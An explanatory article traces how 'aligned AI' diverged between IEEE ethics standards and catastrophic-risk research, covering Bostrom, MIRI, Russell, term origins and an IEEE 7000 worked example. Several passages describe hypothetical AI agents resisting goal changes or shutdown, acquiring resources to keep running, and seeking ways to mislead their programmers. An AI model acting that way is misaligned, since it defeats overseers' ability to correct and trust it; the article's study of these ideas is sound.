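# What "aligned AI" means in engineering ethics standards and in catastrophic-risk research, and how the meanings diverged

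## Background: the communities and their vocabulary before 2014

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), alignment means agreement between an AI system and what people want or value. Specialists use the word in two main ways. In the standards sense, which comes from people who write ethics guidance for engineers, a system is aligned if its makers designed it to follow the values and norms of the people it affects and can show that it does. In the goal sense, which comes from people who study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a system is aligned if what it tries to achieve matches what its operators, or people generally, want.

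Two experts can therefore both call a system aligned and make largely unrelated claims. Suppose a city housing office uses a program to rank applicants for flats. A standards specialist reads the project's records and finds that the developers consulted applicants and tenants, recorded their concerns about privacy and fair treatment, and checked the rankings against those concerns. She calls the program aligned. A machine-learning researcher tests the program on unusual cases to find out whether it ranks people by need, as the office intended, or by something that was only correlated with need in the training data. He also calls it aligned. Either could be right while the other is wrong. The program might do exactly what the officials want even though applicants consider it unjust, or it might fail to rank by need even though the developers consulted people thoroughly.

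Both communities adopted the word "aligned" between about 2014 and 2016. Before then, each had its own terms and mostly its own institutions.

### Standards writers, value-sensitive designers and fairness researchers

A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed specifications or procedures, so that products from different makers work together or buyers know what they are getting. Wi-Fi, for example, is based on a standard published by IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association whose standards arm is the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA).

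IEEE SA's *Globally Open Consensus-Driven Standards Development* (2026) describes how a standard is developed. People or organisations who see a need for one submit a proposal. If it is approved, a working group forms and drafts the text, making compromises and often building on documents that members bring. A wider group with an interest in the subject then votes on the draft, and if there is broad consensus, the IEEE Standards Board votes too. IEEE says anyone with a direct and material interest may join the working group, so the drafters can include company engineers, academics and independent consultants.

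IEEE is a private association that cannot make law, so its standards are not binding on their own. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* describes its business as "voluntary consensus standardization". A course text from the Jean Monnet Program explains that international trade rules also treat conformity with a standard as voluntary, while a technical regulation is mandatory. A standard gains force when a government cites it or a customer writes it into a contract. These conditions limit what "aligned" could usefully mean in a standard, because people with different interests have to approve the wording by vote, and a company that follows it needs some way to show an outsider that it did.

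In April 2016, IEEE launched its main effort on the ethics of AI, the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. More than 100 people wrote the first version of the initiative's guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and by the second version IEEE counted over 250 members. Members also proposed formal standards, the IEEE 7000 series, on topics from data privacy to fail-safe design. The engineers, ethicists and lawyers who wrote the guidance and the standards make up the ethics-standards community.

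A related academic tradition, value-sensitive design, is considerably older. Batya Friedman, who later co-founded a laboratory for the subject at the University of Washington, began it in the 1990s as a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology, through conceptual, empirical and technical work. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value broadly as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which includes both morning tea and privacy.

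The method also considers the values of stakeholders, meaning everyone who uses a system or is affected by it. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with the system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without interacting with either. It gives the example of computerised medical records, whose designers had often focused on doctors, hospitals and insurers and paid too little attention to patients. Friedman and colleagues also thought that a designer could not fix a technology's values once and for all. An online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes it easier to hold colleagues to account and harder to keep anything private, but what happens in a given office also depends on how people there use it.

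Their list of values includes freedom from bias, for which they cite a 1996 paper by Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. They define bias as systematic unfairness to individuals or groups, whether it comes from existing social prejudice, technical choices or the circumstances of use. Such bias is a subject of fairness research, the academic study of bias, accountability and transparency in deployed systems.

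Fairness researchers and standards writers are different groups. Fairness researchers mostly write for other academics and have their own workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which started in 2014, and a conference, which started in 2018. Standards writers negotiate texts for companies to adopt. There is some overlap, since one IEEE project, P7003, aims to give developers procedures for avoiding algorithmic bias. But much of the later evidence about relations between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" covers only fairness researchers and may not apply to an IEEE committee.

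### Researchers concerned with catastrophe

The catastrophic-risk community studies how advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Its oldest organisation devoted to AI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, formerly the Singularity Institute, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did his early work. *Existential risk*, by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, records that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study risks of this kind. Two more organisations were founded as the vocabulary was changing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research and organises conferences and open letters, dates from 2014. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of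 a leading AI textbook.

These researchers use a few concepts that standards writers seldom need, including existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal risk, a recession a local one, and the thinning of the ozone layer a global one, but all three are endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A conventional world war would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually rebuild. Bostrom concluded that trial and error, which has taught people to manage car accidents and epidemics, is useless against a disaster that can happen only once. Standards bodies, by contrast, expect to revise their documents as they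 gain experience.

The risk that most concerned Bostrom came from superintelligence. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines this as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, falls well short of this definition because it could only play chess.

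He thought the danger lay in what such a system would pursue. An objective function is the quantity an AI system is built or trained to maximise. For a chess program, it can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For an agent that acts in the wider world, the equivalent is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. For each action, the agent multiplies the number for each possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total. Anything its designers left out of the utility function doesn't affect its choice, however much people care about it. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

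Bostrom thought that an AI's makers could not correct a mistaken goal afterwards, because an agent judges every option, including changing its own goals, by the goals it has now. If it wants X, and wanting Y instead would make X less likely, it has a reason to refuse the change. Friendly and disastrous goals would therefore both persist, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the goal chosen at the start. He limited the argument to systems with a definite, clearly identifiable top goal, and granted that human beings may not have one.

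Bostrom also wrote that the ethical issues of superintelligence are "quite distinct" from those of existing automation and information systems, which were the systems value-sensitive designers worked on. This distinction bears on the later dispute over terminology, but it was never absolute. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed near-term problems, the safety of AI as it approaches human intelligence, and the moral status of machines, all under the heading of ethics.

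### Norbert Wiener as a common ancestor

Both traditions trace their origins to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that a machine can produce nothing its makers did not put in. Programs that learned to play checkers already contradicted this belief, because after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training they could beat the person who had programmed them.

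Speed made this worse, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it. Even sound human criticism can then come too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In a graver example, a machine trained on war games would sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points if the rules for scoring a victory did not match what the country actually wanted. Wiener concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

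Catastrophic-risk researchers saw their own concerns in Wiener's work. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes that the paper overlaps strongly with the themes of that online forum, which hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. On the engineering-ethics side, Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* credits Wiener with founding information ethics and includes value-sensitive design in the later work that followed from it. Friedman and colleagues also name him as a forerunner.

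The two sides draw on different parts of Wiener's work, though. Friedman and colleagues cite a text from the 1950s, in which he argued that technology could help create a more just society if people took control of it. Bynum relies mainly on *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener's book of the same decade. That book also describes a factory, which is fully automatic and runs just as its owners wish. The owners may grow very rich while the workers they have laid off, and society in general, bear the cost. Wiener met union leaders, managers and policy makers to discuss rules that might prevent this. A better-specified goal would have saved the bottle manufacturer but would not have helped the laid-off workers, whose problem was that nobody had given their interests any weight.

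### The terms each side used

People working on the ethics of existing technology used several labels besides the general term "computer ethics", including "value-sensitive design" and "machine ethics". Machine ethics is the study of how an artificial agent should behave, and some of its researchers tried to build moral rules or moral reasoning into machines. It fits this group a little awkwardly because it concerns the conduct of machines rather than of the people who design them.

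The third was responsible innovation, a phrase from European research policy, where the verb "align" was in use before 2014. The European Commission's *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2012) calls on researchers, companies, policy makers and citizens to work together to "better align" research and its outcomes with the values, needs and expectations of European society. The verb applied to the whole process of research and innovation, not to AI in particular. The leaflet shows that this usage was available, but does not prove that anyone at IEEE took the word from the Commission.

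In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, von Schomberg (2013) acknowledged that the term had no agreed definition. He objected that governments check products for safety, quality and efficacy but leave it to the market to decide what counts as a benefit. He argued that public research should aim at the right results. Because modern societies contain competing views of the good life, he defined those results using goals that Europeans had already agreed to democratically in the Treaty on European Union, such as social justice and environmental protection.

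Catastrophic-risk researchers spoke of "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described design features that Yudkowsky thought would produce a benevolent mind. The capital F marked a technical term for a system that would reliably do good, whether or not its manner was friendly. The name soon caused trouble, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) included a "misleading terminology alert" near the start. It proposed that such a system should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Bostrom, who adopted "friendliness" as the right top goal for a superintelligence, held that all humans and probably many other sentient creatures should share in the benefits, and he warned against building one to serve only its creators. This community thus already distinguished between a system that obeys its operator and one that serves everybody.

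The other common phrase was "the control problem", which meant getting a superintelligence to do what its makers want, or at least to do no harm. The *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, records much of this vocabulary, most of it from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some terms describe ways to limit what an AI can do. "Boxing" reduces its contact with the outside world, and "stunting" restricts its capabilities or information. Other terms concern what the AI wants. In "direct specification", programmers work out what humans value and write it into the system, while the "value loading problem" is how to get an AI to pursue human values by any method. The glossary has no entry for "alignment", so researchers could evidently describe their subject in detail without the word, but the glossary is undated and can't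 show when the word spread.

### Three questions to put to any use of the word

"Aligned" can describe a finished product, a design process, or an agent's goals. The European Commission meant a process, Yudkowsky's Friendly AI concerned an agent's goals, and the housing office's program could be called aligned in any of the three senses.

It also matters whose wishes, or what standard, a system matches. Wiener's automatic factory matched the wishes of its owners but not those of its workers. Value-sensitive designers consider everyone a system affects, von Schomberg took a treaty as the standard, and Yudkowsky took the wishes of an idealised humanity that nobody can consult.

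An auditor can read the minutes of a consultation, and a tester can compare a program's rankings with what its designers promised. An agent's goals are harder to check, because a system whose goals differ from its makers' can still behave well under test if both sets of goals have called for the same actions so far. Before 2014 there was no superintelligent system to test, so claims about superintelligence rested on argument.

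## Where each community got the word, 2014 to 2016

Two groups wrote about aligning technology with human interests or values in the same week of November 2014: MIRI's researchers in Berkeley, in drafts of a research agenda, and delegates to a European Union conference in Rome, in a declaration on science policy. The phrase "AI alignment" comes mainly from MIRI, while IEEE's leaders later explained their own work in the language of European science policy.

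### From "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI"

MIRI switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" within about a month in late 2014. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced "Corrigibility" on 18 October, still placed the topic within "Friendly AI research". Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later reported that drafts of its research agenda used "Friendly AI" as late as 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Before the switch, MIRI had used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

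Stuart Russell used the word in public that same month, in an invited reply to a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The online magazine Edge published the talk, *The Myth Of AI*, on 14 November. In it, Lanier (2014) argued that fear of a machine takeover adds a layer of religious thinking to a technical field. He worried more about present harms, such as translation programs that rely on examples from millions of human translators who are not paid for them. On 18 November, MIRI complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some participants had probably not yet read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Russell's reply, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, appeared in the second half of the month, so it could have come out just before or just after MIRI's draft of 20 November.

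Russell thought the danger was machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective. The objective a designer writes down "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", and nobody can state those values exactly. A capable system will also act to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

Russell added that when *n* variables describe a situation and the objective depends on only *k* of them, a system that optimises the objective will often push the other variables to extreme values. For example, if a taxi company scored its driverless cars only on journey time and fuel use, nothing in the score would stop a car from making its passenger uncomfortable or endangering a cyclist to save a second. Russell compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

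Russell's remedy was to change the field's goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He called this task the "value alignment problem" and thought that even fairly unintelligent machines would pose it if they worked among people. In a later piece for Edge, he gave domestic robots and self-driving cars as examples. A robot might watch its owner make coffee in the morning and infer that the owner values morning coffee. It could then take that preference into account without wanting coffee itself. Russell's phrase therefore covered both superintelligence and ordinary products, which IEEE would soon be writing about.

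MIRI released its finished agenda on 23 December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They saw three challenges in building one. The system has to pursue the goals its makers give it, even in situations they never imagined. The makers have to specify goals that are actually beneficial. Because their first version will contain mistakes, the system also has to cooperate when they try to fix it.

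Soares and Fallenstein did not think good test results could establish alignment. They cited an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. If a system could do catastrophic damage, they wanted a theoretical explanation of why it would behave well.

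The agenda used its new word, "aligned", in two senses. Under the definition, an aligned system meets all three challenges. A few paragraphs later, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that reliable and error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if they are also "aligned with human interests", which limits alignment to the choice of goals. Researchers were still arguing over the broad and narrow readings years later.

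### Who coined the term

Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. According to a fuller account from inside MIRI, based partly on a conversation with Yudkowsky, Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace "the Friendly AI problem" now that more people were taking the field seriously, and both disliked Bostrom's phrase "the control problem". Russell then proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation. Soares skimmed this account and said it did not quite match his memory.

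Russell said he had not coined the name, according to the host of an event where he spoke, who had asked him about it.

Soares and Yudkowsky give a third account of the term's origin in "Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the 2014 paper on corrigibility also introduced the term "AI alignment problem".

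The published text of that paper does not support those claims. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, including by shutting it down. The version they presented at a workshop in January 2015 contains the word "aligned" twice but not the phrase "alignment problem".

One of the two uses of "aligned" is in an argument about penalties. Suppose programmers fear that an agent will deceive them about its goals, so they penalize it for deception. The agent still benefits if they believe something false, so it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that their definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues conclude that an agent with a reason to run such a search has interests that "aren't aligned with the programmers'", even if the search fails. Elsewhere they wish for a system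 "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations". Both passages use "aligned" in its ordinary English sense, for interests that agree, and the paper calls the problem corrigibility. An earlier draft might have used different words, but MIRI's announcement in October still called the field Friendly AI. The claim would fit the December agenda much better.

The other two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a person can suggest a term without having invented it. Shapiro and Shachter had already written about value alignment in a 2002 paper for an AI conference, though few people cited it. Russell may have known their paper or arrived at the phrase independently. The usage is older outside AI. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a 2025 post on a linguistics blog, agrees with a reader who credited the AI usage to Yudkowsky's circle, but points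 out that the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt published "Aligning actions" in 1976.

Yudkowsky gives Russell part of the credit. He began a reference page, *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), in March 2015 and revised it until January 2017. *AI alignment* attributes the term "value alignment problem" to Russell and treats that problem as the main part of a larger subject. The most likely history is that Russell brought "value alignment" to MIRI in 2014 and MIRI adapted it into "AI alignment". This account rests mainly on the memories of people at MIRI, since nobody has published a record of the conversation.

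### Why MIRI left out "value"

According to Bensinger, MIRI preferred "AI alignment" to Russell's longer phrase because it did not want people to mistake value learning (getting a system to learn what people value) for the whole problem. A system could learn human values accurately and still fail in other ways, for instance by building a more powerful successor that did not share them.

He also found the term "value alignment" confusing. It can suggest that people and machines each have values and that someone has to reconcile them. But in everyday English, values belong mostly to people, and "goals" or "preferences" are more neutral words for what a machine pursues. Yudkowsky had also long used "values" only for what humanity truly prefers.

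In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky illustrates the new name by comparing the task to pointing a rocket, which needs a direction once somebody has built it. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares object that "AI control" sounds like building a machine that wants bad things and then forcing it to do good ones.

MIRI and Russell gradually discovered that they understood "Friendly AI", the name they were replacing, somewhat differently. According to the account from inside MIRI, Russell wanted to give machines good goals that defer to people, while MIRI was interested in anything that would produce good outcomes, including limits on what a machine could do. A tightly restricted system with doubtful goals could be a partial success under MIRI's reading, but its goals would still be the problem under Russell's.

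### How the term spread

Russell's version of the phrase spread first through research funding and conferences. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) lists a $342,727 grant from the Future of Life Institute for Russell's project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", which aimed to help AI systems learn people's preferences by observing them. In 2017 the institute included "Value Alignment" in a set of principles that many AI researchers signed. The principle is that designers should ensure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems align with human values. MIRI's second agenda, Taylor (2016), cites Russell's Edge essay for two of the main technical obstacles, but by then MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators".

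The shorter term, "alignment", took longer to catch on. The AI researcher known online as davidad traced its progress in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, an answer on LessWrong. Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, was using "alignment" in 2016 but still preferred "AI control" for the problem of keeping AI systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing. By 2018 he had renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment". In davidad's view, the term took off in April 2018, when Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, used it for a newsletter summarising new research. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, took the name that July. In April 2020 Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment", and in October Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought the phrase to general readers.

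By then Russell had largely moved on to other terms. He spoke of "provably beneficial" AI and used "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book, although, according to MIRI, he had disliked a similar phrase five years earlier. Because Russell's terms had changed, davidad concluded that nearly everyone who now says "AI alignment", including the teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, got it at least partly from MIRI.

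This is plausible for the two-word term, but people outside MIRI's circle also learned the longer one directly from Russell. An ethics scholar wrote *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, just after attending a workshop and conference on beneficial AI. The scholar credited Russell with the phrase and complained that nobody seemed clear about the terms. When pressed, AI researchers at the event usually said that "value-aligned" meant aligned with the user's values, whereas Russell had written of the human race. The scholar objected that a user's wants are only preferences. An assistant sent to collect medicine should also pay for it and wait its turn, because other people have rights whatever the user prefers.

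### The Rome Declaration and IEEE

The European usage came out of research policy. The final draft of the *Rome Declaration on Responsible Research and Innovation in Europe* is dated 21 November 2014. MIRI had switched to "aligned AI" by the day before. The declaration defines responsible research and innovation as the continuing process of "aligning research and innovation to the values, needs and expectations of society". Research Professional News reported that, according to the Italian presidency of the EU's Council of Ministers, those attending the three-day conference had signed it.

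The matching dates are a coincidence, because officials were using a stock phrase that was at least two years old. The European Commission had used almost the same wording in its 2012 leaflet, and an EU Council paper from the month of the conference, *Science with and for Society* (2014), repeats the aim "to better align" research outcomes with society's values.

The declaration also applies alignment to a different object, the entire system of research, from setting agendas to applying the results. It does not mention AI or the goals of machines. The values include the EU's founding principles, such as dignity, equality and the rule of law. Researchers, businesses and civil society are to share responsibility for the outcome, and research funders are to monitor how well institutions do this.

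IEEE began its work on AI ethics in late 2015 and launched the Global Initiative publicly in April 2016. The initiative used the word "aligned" later that year in the title of its guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its original name had referred instead to "Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems".

Konstantinos Karachalios, who led IEEE SA, said in IEEE's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development* that he wanted the launch to get beyond both fear and uncritical admiration of the technology, and to show that "aligning technology with ethical values" would help innovation. He did not say whose fear he meant, but Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had by then publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

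Karachalios named value-sensitive design and responsible innovation as methods for engineers to follow. He quoted the website RRI Tools, which defines responsible innovation as involving society early in research "to align its outcomes with the values of society". John Havens, the initiative's executive director, used the same quotation in an article for IEEE and a few lines later called the work "this alignment process". Havens chaired the group drafting the first standard in the 7000 series. He hoped that a company could eventually earn a certificate by showing that it had analysed the values of the people its product affects and built the product to match them.

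These articles are the best evidence that IEEE's usage came from Europe, but both men wrote them after the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* had come out. The articles show how IEEE's leaders explained the word once they had adopted it, and they may have chosen it for other reasons and found a respectable source later. Havens, whose earlier career included public relations, also used "align" as managers commonly do. He wrote of companies that had "aligned their core values around sustaining the planet" and hoped that they would treat people's values similarly. He could easily have arrived at "ethically aligned" without a European declaration.

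### Whether one side borrowed from the other

MIRI almost certainly did not take the word from the Europeans. People at MIRI trace it to Russell, and none of their accounts mentions research policy.

It is harder to rule out that IEEE borrowed the word, because the two communities had members in common. Richard Mallah worked on AI projects at the Future of Life Institute and took part in the IEEE initiative. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who joined IBM, advised the institute and served on the initiative's executive committee. Either of them could have heard Russell's phrase well before IEEE chose its title. The communities also shared some venues. When MIRI announced the corrigibility paper, it mentioned that a workshop on AI and ethics had accepted the paper, so researchers interested in ethics could have come across "aligned" in its catastrophic-risk sense by January 2015.

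Such contact makes borrowing possible but doesn't show that it happened. The verb "align" had an independent history in European policy, and the methods that Karachalios and Havens recommended came from that tradition and from value-sensitive design. Most probably, IEEE's writers already had a use for "align" and some of them also knew Russell's "value alignment", which may have made the word more attractive for a document about AI. Only the initiative's correspondence from 2016 could show who proposed the title *Ethically Aligned Design*, and whether that person had European policy, Russell's work or neither in mind.

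## How value-sensitive design and IEEE 7000 turn values into requirements

Wherever IEEE got the word "aligned", it still needed a way for engineers to learn what people value and build products accordingly. Value-sensitive design offered a method. In 2021 IEEE published IEEE 7000, a standard that turned a related method into a procedure with documents an outsider can check.

### Value-sensitive design

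A team using value-sensitive design carries out three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, it works out who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and what each value means. In the empirical investigation, it interviews or observes stakeholders to learn how they understand those values and which matter most to them. In the technical investigation, it studies how existing technology helps or harms the values and looks for a better design. The team can do these in any order and repeat them as it learns more.

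A team can start from a value, a technology or a setting. In *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020), the team then identifies direct and indirect stakeholders, lists the benefits and harms for each group, and matches these to values. The team can then see where values conflict.

Friedman and colleagues supply a starting list of 13 values, including privacy, autonomy, courtesy and calmness. Some later researchers prefer to let stakeholders name the values. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) describes weaknesses in both approaches. A list can omit a value that matters in a particular setting, but stakeholders can also fail to mention something important, and the team may not have found all the stakeholders.

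### From value to norm to requirement

Engineers cannot build a value such as autonomy directly. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed breaking values down through a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is something designers should do or avoid for the sake of the value, and a requirement specifies what that means for the product.

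IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* uses autonomy as an example. One norm is to choose whatever option supports users' autonomy, and another is to refrain from steering their decisions. These norms lead to requirements such as always showing users the available options and the pros and cons of each.

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) points out that the links between levels of the hierarchy are not deductive. Someone could value autonomy highly and still reject the requirement to show every option, perhaps because long lists confuse people. The hierarchy can't settle that disagreement, but a critic can use it to identify which step to challenge. Van de Poel devised it for engineering in general, and one of his examples, according to Delft Design for Values (2018), was the design of a system for keeping chickens.

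### Sarah Spiekermann and the making of IEEE 7000

Value-sensitive design leaves a team a lot of freedom. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, thought companies needed a stricter process. She helped start the IEEE 7000 project in 2016, served as vice-chair of its working group until 2021 and was the main author of the early drafts. On the website Technology and Society, she recalled that the group started from her textbook, *Ethical IT Innovation*. An early project description on StandICT.eu also lists value-sensitive design among the expected inputs.

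Spiekermann calls her approach value-based engineering. She and Till Winkler, her doctoral student and a fellow member of the working group, described it in two articles, which give their own views and not IEEE's official position. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) appeared while the standard was still a draft, and *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) appeared after the standard was published. According to the 2020 article, more than 30 experts took part in the standard's development and sent in over 1,000 comments and change requests.

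IEEE's Standards Board approved IEEE 7000 on 16 June 2021. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies, then adopted it through a fast-track procedure. Voting on the final ISO/IEC/IEEE draft ran from 20 May to 7 October 2022. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), reproduces the IEEE text and was published that November as standard 24748-7000. The standard covers products and services of all kinds, and an annex of about two pages deals with control over AI systems.

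### The procedure, worked through for a voice assistant

Suppose a company wants to sell a voice assistant to people over 75 who live alone. The device will make phone calls, chat, remind them to take their medicine, and alert a relative when they ask for help. The product and its figures are imaginary, but the steps follow IEEE 7000 as Spiekermann and Winkler explain it.

| Step | Input | Output |
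|---|---|---|
| Describe the intended use | A product idea | A concept of operations and a description of each setting |
| Identify stakeholders | The concept of operations and the settings | A list of direct and indirect stakeholders, and people to represent them |
| Elicit values | Representatives' answers to a set of ethical questions | Core values, each with the qualities that support or undermine it |
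| Rank the core values | The core values, the law and the company's principles | An order of priority that executives endorse |
| Derive ethical value requirements | The ranked values and their qualities | Requirements, with thresholds where possible |
| Design against risk | The requirements and the threats to them | Controls, which become system requirements |
| Keep a transparent record | Decisions and results from every step | A Value Register that links each feature to a value |

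The team begins with a concept of operations, an outline of what the system does, what it consists of and where its data goes. Here, speech travels from the kitchen to a cloud provider, then to another firm's language model, and sometimes to a daughter's phone. The team has to include these partners because a leak at the cloud provider would harm residents even if the company itself is careful. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend visiting the places where people will use the product and imagining those places with the product in wide use.

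The next step is to list the stakeholders. Residents, relatives who receive alerts and housing associations that buy the device are direct stakeholders. Visiting carers are indirect stakeholders, because the microphone may pick up their conversations. For a telemedicine start-up that Spiekermann and Winkler studied, the list had 20 groups, including young doctors who did not yet have the reputation to earn a good rating on the service.

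Representatives of these groups then answer questions drawn from three ethical theories. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, so the representatives consider what good and harm the assistant would do if many people used it. For example, it could bring faster help after a fall, but recordings could be stolen. Virtue ethics is about character, so they consider how long-term use would change people. Relatives might get out of the habit of visiting. Duty ethics is about principles that a person would want everyone to follow, and a representative might insist that nobody should be monitored at home without consent. Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question based on it.

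The telemedicine company's business plan had anticipated 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. In response to these questions, its stakeholder representatives identified 253 potential benefits to values and 214 potential harms. The most original ideas about character and relationships came from the virtue question, including the worry that doctors who rate each other might become competitive and dishonest. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an empirical comparison of ethical theories, likewise concluded that different theories bring out different perspectives and that designers should use several.

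A specialist called a Value Lead groups the answers into core values and their qualities. For the voice assistant, the core values might be dependable help, privacy and companionship. The team then draws on law and philosophy to add what the answers missed in each group, because people who mention privacy may think of secret recordings but not of their right to obtain a copy of their data.

The Value Lead should not hand out a list of values beforehand. Spiekermann and Winkler report that students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list of values that included privacy, named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers. It concluded that helpfulness was the system's most important value, and that privacy mattered less to these customers once they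 got help in return.

Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values using seven criteria. Among other things, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, the company should not use people merely as a means, and its leaders should be able to accept personal responsibility for the ranking. The executives and representatives also consider ethical guidelines and the law. Residents might rank dependable help far above privacy, but privacy would move back up the list because of data-protection law. Suppose the company settles on dependable help, then privacy, then companionship.

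For each core value and quality, the team writes at least one ethical value requirement. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the device. For example, if the product promises help at night, the company must employ people to answer the calls. For each technical requirement, the team considers what could prevent the device from meeting it and designs a control against each threat. Where health, security or another critical value is at stake, the team also assesses the likely damage and records any remaining risk.

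An extract from the assistant's Value Register could then look like this:

| Core value and quality | Ethical value requirement | Threat | System requirement and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable help: speed | A call for help reaches a person quickly at any hour | The daughter's phone is off | After 60 seconds the call passes to a staffed line. Of 200 test calls, at least 198 reach a person within two minutes. |
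| Privacy: control over recording | A resident can stop the recording without assistance | The device does not understand a quiet or slurred command | A switch cuts power to the microphone. In a trial, at least 19 of 20 residents can use it within ten seconds. |
| Companionship: human contact | The device supports contact with friends and family | Residents talk to the device and stop phoning people | The device regularly offers to call a friend. Over a six-month trial, the average number of calls and visits does not fall. |

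The full register also records who took part, where they disagreed, which executives signed the priorities and which engineers accepted the remaining risks. After launch, the company adds evidence about whether the values were realised and repeats the analysis if they were not. Spiekermann and Winkler contrast this record with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which it took months to establish who had decided to build the misleading software.

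### What conformity shows

A company that conforms to IEEE 7000 can show that it followed a process by producing the list of people it consulted, the reasons for its priorities and the results of its tests. IEEE's notices at the front of the standard state that IEEE standards do not guarantee safety and that following one is no substitute for obeying the law. The scope statement in the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition adds that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy.

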